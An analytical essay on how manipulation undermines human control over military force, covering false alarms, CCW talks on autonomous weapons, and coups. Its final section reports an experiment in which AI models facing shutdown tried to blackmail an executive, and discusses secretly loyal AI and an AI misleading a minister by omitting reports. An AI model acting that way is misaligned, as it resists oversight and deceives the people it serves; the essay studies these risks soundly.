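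An army can forbid superiors from punishing people who object, and it can require that a written objection stay attached to the report until it reaches the person who decides. The second rule would have helped Colin Powell, whose staff never heard about the CIA's internal dispute. It is harder to stop a resentful superior from denying the objector a promotion two years later. There is little direct evidence on how well formal protection works in military decisions, and the obedience experiments leave it unclear how much one open refusal encourages others.

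If nobody objects to a plan, a leader can assign someone to argue against it. After the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a handbook encouraging staff to challenge plans, and in 2022 it set up an office whose work includes testing assumptions. The inquiry found that nobody had examined the possibility that Iraq had no banned weapons, which an assigned critic might have raised. But the group knows that an assigned critic has been told to object. In a 2001 study of laboratory groups, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than people told to play devil's advocate.

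Critics can also push a government towards force, because those whose only task is to look for overlooked threats will usually find some. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of Soviet military power. The group thought the agency was too complacent, and the agency revised its estimates, but many of Team B's most alarming claims turned out to be wrong.

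### Time and training

A compulsory delay protects against a manipulator who relies on haste. The ICRC notes that militaries recognise "tactical patience", or slowing down before an attack, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. It adds that hurried decisions based on software could escalate a conflict between states. But extra time helps only if people use it to find new information, because an officer who spends it rereading a forged file may just become more confident in the file.

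How long a leader can wait before acting depends partly on his weapons. Soviet planners expected only about 15% of their mobile missile launchers to survive an American attack, but thought the survivors could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A leader who can retaliate after an attack loses less by waiting, which raises his action threshold. Russia may now rely less on retaliating after an attack, because its published doctrine has included since 2020 the possibility that it might use nuclear weapons on receiving reliable data of a missile launch. Podvig suspects that the basic procedure has not changed and that the wording may be meant to keep opponents uncertain.

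Training people not to trust software too much is a plausible safeguard, but it is largely untested. The West Point study compared cadets with civilians and did not test a course. A short course might backfire if a little knowledge of AI makes people trust it too much, as Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggests. CSET recommends testing operators who take part in lethal operations, regularly recertifying their units, and having an officer in each unit ensure that software faults and users' mistakes are recorded. Those records would eventually provide some of the missing evidence. An army could learn more quickly by planting known errors in target lists during exercises and counting how many its officers catch.

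### When the warning is real

Every check takes time, and a real attack may leave very little. Hart and Goldwater write that land-based missiles took about 30 minutes to reach the United States from the Soviet Union, and that submarine-launched missiles could arrive sooner and destroy many of the radars and command posts. If an officer waited for a second sensor to confirm the attack, the missiles might already have destroyed that sensor.

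In the two-sensor example, a leader who strikes only when both sensors agree will miss about one more attack in every 100, but will avoid about 9,900 mistaken strikes in a million alerts. Waiting for the second sensor is better unless missing an attack is about 10,000 times as bad as striking by mistake.

Governments can make waiting less risky by taking reversible steps first. During the June 1980 alarms, American bomber crews started their engines but did not take off. Hart and Goldwater considered this prudent and concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, but GAO (1985) told Congress that the forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". One airborne command post in the Pacific took off even after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat, because its crew was already following alert procedure. An opponent who sees such preparations may begin his own.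 When journalists asked an American official about this danger in 1980, he said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

People who have seen many false alarms may also ignore a real one. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that officials handled such events with a "complacency" that disturbed him. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the crews who had recognised the data as false could have coped with a real attack that began with a burst of nonsense on their screens.

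Israel had a similar problem in 1973. In May its forces prepared for an Egyptian attack that did not come. In October Egypt again massed troops at the Suez Canal, under cover of an exercise, and Israeli military intelligence still rated war unlikely the day before Egypt and Syria attacked. The false alarm in May was one reason for this mistake. Another was that senior intelligence officers firmly believed Egypt was not ready to fight. But an attacker can create false alarms on purpose, and each one the defender correctly dismisses makes the real attack easier to dismiss.

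## Does keeping a human in control of weapons solve the problem?

Calling a minister back or waiting for a second radar checks the information behind a decision. Diplomats in Geneva have spent more than ten years discussing a different safeguard, keeping people in control of the weapons themselves. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked out what an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) might contain.

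### What counts as an autonomous weapon

By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS had provisionally defined an autonomous weapon in its *Rolling text* (2025) as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A person may still set the parameters in advance. For example, a drone that finds and attacks tanks in a valley on its own is an autonomous weapon even if an officer chose the valley and the type of target.

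The group's final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, uses a different definition. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the new wording, which covers weapons and components "operating together" that can find and kill a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day of the talks that what matters is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended.

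Neither definition covers software that sways the person who fires. Suppose a program convinces an officer that a clinic is a command post, and he launches a missile at it. Because he intervened, rules on autonomous weapons do not apply to the attack. Nor would they apply to the man who rang President Zardari in 2008, since he had no weapon. The definitions also do not say how much thought an intervention requires. An officer who approves a target after 20 seconds intervenes just as much as one who spends an hour on it.

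The chair also distinguished between a class of targets and a specific group that the attackers have picked out, such as one particular formation. A weapon that itself chooses targets within a class is autonomous, but one that people send against a specific group apparently is not. If someone convinces the attackers that a column of ambulances is an enemy formation and they send a drone after it, the choice of target will legally count as a human one.

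The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk! that the phrase "functionally integrated" suggested a component counted as part of a weapon only if the weapon needed it. A weather station, for example, was not part of a missile battery that could fire without its data. Sari sees a complication in covering components that merely operate together, because these might include a program that analyses sensor data for a whole network, if some weapons on the network can attack by themselves. States might then have to review the program's legality before using it, as the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

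The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old. Even if Sari is right, the program would fall under the definition only because of the weapons it might support. On a network where people fire every weapon, the same program could mislead all of those people and still fall outside the definition.

The December draft did address the risk that machines mislead their operators, by calling on states to train operators, give them understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias. These measures are sensible, but they protect the operators of autonomous weapons, who make fewer decisions about particular targets than the officer with the missile does.

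The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed restricting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, which would make some deceptions harder. If soldiers borrow a civilian bus, it may be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike, so an attack on it depends on recent information about who is using it. A warship remains a military object, and making a ferry look like one is harder than lying about who is on a bus. Earlier drafts contained this limit, but the draft before the group in August 2026 did not.

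### The Review Conference and other forums

The CCW decides by consensus. JURIST reports that at its Review Conference in November 2026, seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push for binding rules, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiating them or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governed these weapons.

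Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened on the last night. At about two in the morning, it still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, the proposal was only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions. The expert group will write this instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will then decide whether it is binding, and any one of them can still block it.

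States also mean different things by human control. Türkiye stated for the record in September that the report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. In the transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia calls human control important but insists that each state should choose its form. Campaigners who had long asked for "meaningful human control" noticed the change in wording. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a September event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

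Software that only advises people is a matter for other forums. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that states might be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider talks on military AI. SIPRI explains that the wider talks have taken place since 2023 in the UN General Assembly and Security Council, and at the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. These forums could deal with targeting software, and perhaps with chatbots that advise ministers.

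So far they have produced declarations and recommendations, and support for the summits has fallen. More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the blueprint from the 2024 summit, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its agreement.

American policy also has a flexible standard. The Pentagon's directive says that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve each attack, because a commander may exercise this judgement earlier, when he decides to send the weapon into an area. The directive covers attempts to deceive the machine, listing spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. But a commander who launches a weapon because of a forged report has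 still exercised the judgement the directive requires.

American nuclear policy has gone further. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This extends human control to preparing the information the president receives. It does not help if one of the people who prepare it lies to the president or believes a lie.

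### The argument from manipulation

The case against relying on human control has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People want a human in control of force because they value human judgement.
2. Human judgement depends on information.
3. Whoever controls the information can often obtain the decision he wants.
4. Therefore a rule that a human must decide does not by itself secure what the rule is for.

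The first premise leaves out that many supporters of human control also want someone to be responsible. When an officer has approved an attack, a court can ask him what he saw and why he agreed, and if he knows this in advance he has a reason to look carefully. But a good lie defeats this purpose too. If the officer is blameless because he believed a forged file, he is only a witness, and investigators have to find the forger, who may be in another country.

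The argument from dignity is harder to dismiss. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that machines, which have neither morality nor mortality, should not have life-and-death power over people. On this view, someone who kills should at least face the fact that he is ending a human life. A pilot can do that even if someone has lied to him about the target. He may agonise over the deaths he expects, and may turn back if he sees a child. An officer who has 20 seconds for each file can hardly do it, even if every file is accurate.

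So human control has some value even when the human is wrong. But governments probably expect it mainly to provide judgement. The December draft said that human judgement and control were needed to ensure that attacks comply with the law, and an attacker can't reliably comply if he is wrong about whom he is attacking.

The second premise is true, but not all of the relevant information comes from the report a person is given. Stanislav Petrov's belief that nobody starts a war with five missiles came from general knowledge, which a faulty satellite could not alter. People also bring values to a decision. If a president has ruled out using nuclear weapons first, whatever the evidence, a forged report of enemy preparations will not persuade him to use them. A deceiver would have to fake an actual nuclear attack, which is much harder.

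The third premise depends on what "often" means. An intelligence chief who designs the alarm can get a strike every time from a president who trusts it completely, but far fewer strikes from one who knows how often it is false. Real leaders are somewhere in between, and one person rarely controls everything a leader sees.

The conclusion holds despite these doubts, because it would be true even if the deceiver succeeded only occasionally. It is also modest, since hardly any safeguard is enough by itself.

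### Whether rules on autonomous weapons are pointless

People can be tricked into committing violence, but this would make regulating autonomous weapons pointless only if tricking people were about as easy as using machines and human control had no other benefits.

Removing the human also does not prevent deception. If someone has listed a school as a barracks, a weapon that attacks every barracks in its database will attack the school. It will not detect children in the yard unless its designers built it to look for them, and no one will have a chance to question the false entry before the weapon strikes.

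However, machines may resist emotional manipulation better than people do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers in war, partly because they feel no fear or anger. Radio broadcasts could not have enraged a drone in Rwanda, but a person who wanted it to kill civilians could have ordered it to, unless its designers had built it to refuse.

Two essays from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good, disagree about whether to campaign for such rules. In *On AI Weapons* (2019), Kyle Bogosian concluded that autonomous weapons were more likely to be a good development than a bad one, though he was quite uncertain, and that opposing them was not worth the effort. He also thought people worried too much about accidents and moral dilemmas and too little about who would control these weapons in a domestic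 struggle for power.

In 2020, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued for rules on autonomous weapons. He feared that cheap ones could become weapons of mass destruction, because a few people could use a very large number of them. He also feared that they might escalate a conflict faster than anyone could stop it. He hoped that governments would learn from a treaty how to manage more dangerous kinds of AI.

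Manipulation weakens the case for rules in one respect, because a human in control will sometimes judge badly. It does not affect Aguirre's point about numbers. Someone who wants to kill 10,000 people by deceiving soldiers has to deceive a government or much of an army. With enough autonomous weapons, he would need only a few skilled technicians. Aguirre's hope that governments would learn from a treaty looks weaker after November 2026, because in Geneva they mostly blocked each other.

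Bogosian opposed the campaign against autonomous weapons, but his worry about domestic power is a strong reason for limiting them. A ruler who turns an army on his own country usually needs many soldiers to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse.

### People who can refuse

In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed, though accounts differ on whether the plotters ever gave a final order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even dictators have always depended on other people to fight and govern for them. If AI could do that work, a small group would no longer have to persuade anyone to help. They also fear that someone could build AI that was secretly loyal to him but seemed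 to serve the state until the day of the coup.

Refusal can be a powerful check even when most people obey. Suppose an order to fire on protesters needs 20 people to comply, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the order will probably fail.

Now suppose that all 20 hear the same false report that the protesters are armed. For simplicity, assume a 90% chance that they all believe it and obey, and a 10% chance that they all see through it and refuse. Each person is still 90% likely to comply, but the chance that all 20 comply has risen from 12% to 90%, because their decisions now depend on the same report. A shared false belief can therefore remove most of the protection that comes from needing many people to comply.

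The original figure of 12% also understates the commander's chance of success in many real plans. If he needs only 15 of the 20 people to comply, he succeeds about 99% of the time, even when they decide independently. Refusal works best when each person does something that nobody else can do. Refusal can also spread, as it seemed to among Milgram's volunteers.

In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army into Beijing against the protesters, and a military court later imprisoned him. Other commanders led his troops in. Britain's ambassador, Alan Donald, reported in a secret cable that soldiers of another army had gone without news for ten days and believed they were going to take part in an exercise. Donald heard this second-hand, and his cable's estimate of 10,000 deaths is far higher than most others. If this is true, the army's leaders hid the operation from the soldiers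 so that they could not refuse to take part before they were in the city.

A deceiver can also cause people to refuse to fight. The fabricated video of President Zelensky in 2022 was an attempt to get Ukrainian soldiers to stop fighting by giving them a false order. How useful the ability to refuse is therefore depends on the information people have when they use it.

Machines could also refuse, if their makers wanted them to. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI not to help with coups and that auditors look for hidden loyalties. But 20 drones running copies of the same software are like the 20 soldiers who heard the same report. They will all obey or all refuse, and anyone who can change the software can change what all of them do.

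### Manipulating people and using machines

| | Manipulating people into using force | Using autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| People needed | Often many, though deceiving one leader may be enough if others obey him | A few to launch and supply them |
| Speed | A false call takes minutes and propaganda may take months, and then people have to act | Seconds for each attack, with many attacks at once |
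| Detection | A lie can look like an ordinary report, but anyone who checks may expose it | Others may see the weapons, but not whether the software lets them attack alone |
| Attribution | Everyone sees who fired, and the deceiver may stay hidden | Wreckage may show who made the weapon, but not who sent it |

The figures in the last example suggest why these two dangers are worse together. When a plan needs 20 people who decide independently, a manipulator has a 12% chance of getting all of them to comply. If autonomous weapons replace 19 of those people, he has to manipulate only one, and his chance rises to 90%. A single commander deceived by a forged report could then release hundreds of weapons before anyone else had read it. The December draft included limits on how many targets a weapon may attack, for how long and over how large an area. These limits would reduce the harm from such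 a mistake even if they did nothing to prevent it.

The easier it is to deceive people, the more it matters how much force one person can release alone. This is the best reply to the claim that manipulation makes rules on autonomous weapons pointless.

Inspectors would find it hard to enforce rules requiring human control, though. A drone that needs a human to approve each attack may look identical to one that does not, and an army could switch between them with a software update. Lies are also hard to detect, but the people who hear them have a reason to check them, while a government that secretly removes human control from its weapons has no reason to tell anyone.

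### An AI system that acts through people

The manipulator might also be an AI system pursuing its own aims. If it persuaded a minister to sign an order for an attack and soldiers carried it out, everyone would have followed the rules on human control while advancing those aims.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, described a related danger in his 2020 essay *Persuasion Tools*. He expected AI to make tools for changing people's minds much more powerful, and feared that supporters of rival ideologies would use them until society could no longer reason well enough to deal with more advanced AI. The tools would not need aims of their own, because people would decide what to use them for. His claim is therefore easier to believe than the claim that an AI system will plot against its users, but it is still a prediction about how well such tools will work.

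There is some evidence for the stronger claim too. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put AI models in charge of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive was about to shut the models down and that he was having an affair. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. This was attempted coercion rather than manipulation, since he would have known why he was giving in. The researchers also designed the story to leave the models few other ways to avoid being replaced. But the experiment shows that a model can try to get its way through a person without being told to.

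Starting a war would be much harder. An AI system with that aim would have to keep to it through many conversations with different people, some of whom would compare notes or consult a rival system. Those conversations would also leave records. In experiments on persuasion, the changes of opinion were fairly small and mostly faded within months. There is no public evidence that any AI system has steered a government towards violence for its own purposes.

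These objections are weaker if officials already depend on the system for their facts. Experiments on persuasion measure how far a chatbot can change opinions people already hold. A minister who asks for a summary of the night's intelligence has no opinion about reports he has not seen, and the system could mislead him by leaving one of them out. The records might not reveal this unless someone compared the summary with the original reports, because every sentence in it could be true.

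An AI system that could fire weapons itself would not need to persuade anyone. If people controlled the weapons, it would have to persuade them first, which is slower and gives each of them a chance to refuse or raise the alarm. The risk of manipulation therefore strengthens the case for human control of weapons, though it also makes that control less likely to be enough.

### Control over more than the final decision

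The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that making the final decision is enough to give a person meaningful control. She argues that digital systems influence how their operators see a situation, and that the systems' speed leaves little room for moral judgement. She still wants binding rules. Løvold quotes her calling the result in November a "damp squib outcome that threatens human control and human life".

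Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, helped write a 2018 open letter supporting Google employees who objected to the company's work on the Pentagon's Maven project. In a 2020 article on algorithmic warfare, she argued that talk of accuracy confuses whether a weapon hits what someone aims it at with whether that person has correctly identified who or what is there. The missile that hit the school in Minab was apparently accurate in the first sense. Neither better guidance nor another approval by someone reading the same record would have saved anyone.

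Their work as a whole suggests that human control should cover how people and buildings become targets, including who chooses the data, what the categories mean and how long people have to object. The evidence on manipulation supports this approach much more than a rule about the final decision, because most of the lies and errors in the historical cases came long before anyone gave an order.

But a wider definition of control could also be easier to evade. If choosing data counts as control, a government might say that humans controlled an attack because an engineer selected some training images three years earlier. Russia wants each state to decide what form control takes, which would allow almost any claim like this. Rules about earlier stages should therefore add to the requirement for a human decision, not replace it. They would also be harder to agree on, because armies are even less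 willing to let outsiders inspect their intelligence files than their weapons.

It may be more practical to start with legal reviews. If Sari is right that the new definition could cover analysis software, states that have joined the First Additional Protocol might have to review some of it before use. They could plant errors to test both the software and the officers using it. Türkiye and the United States have not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy already requires legal reviews of new weapons, and the Pentagon could test its targeting software in the same way.
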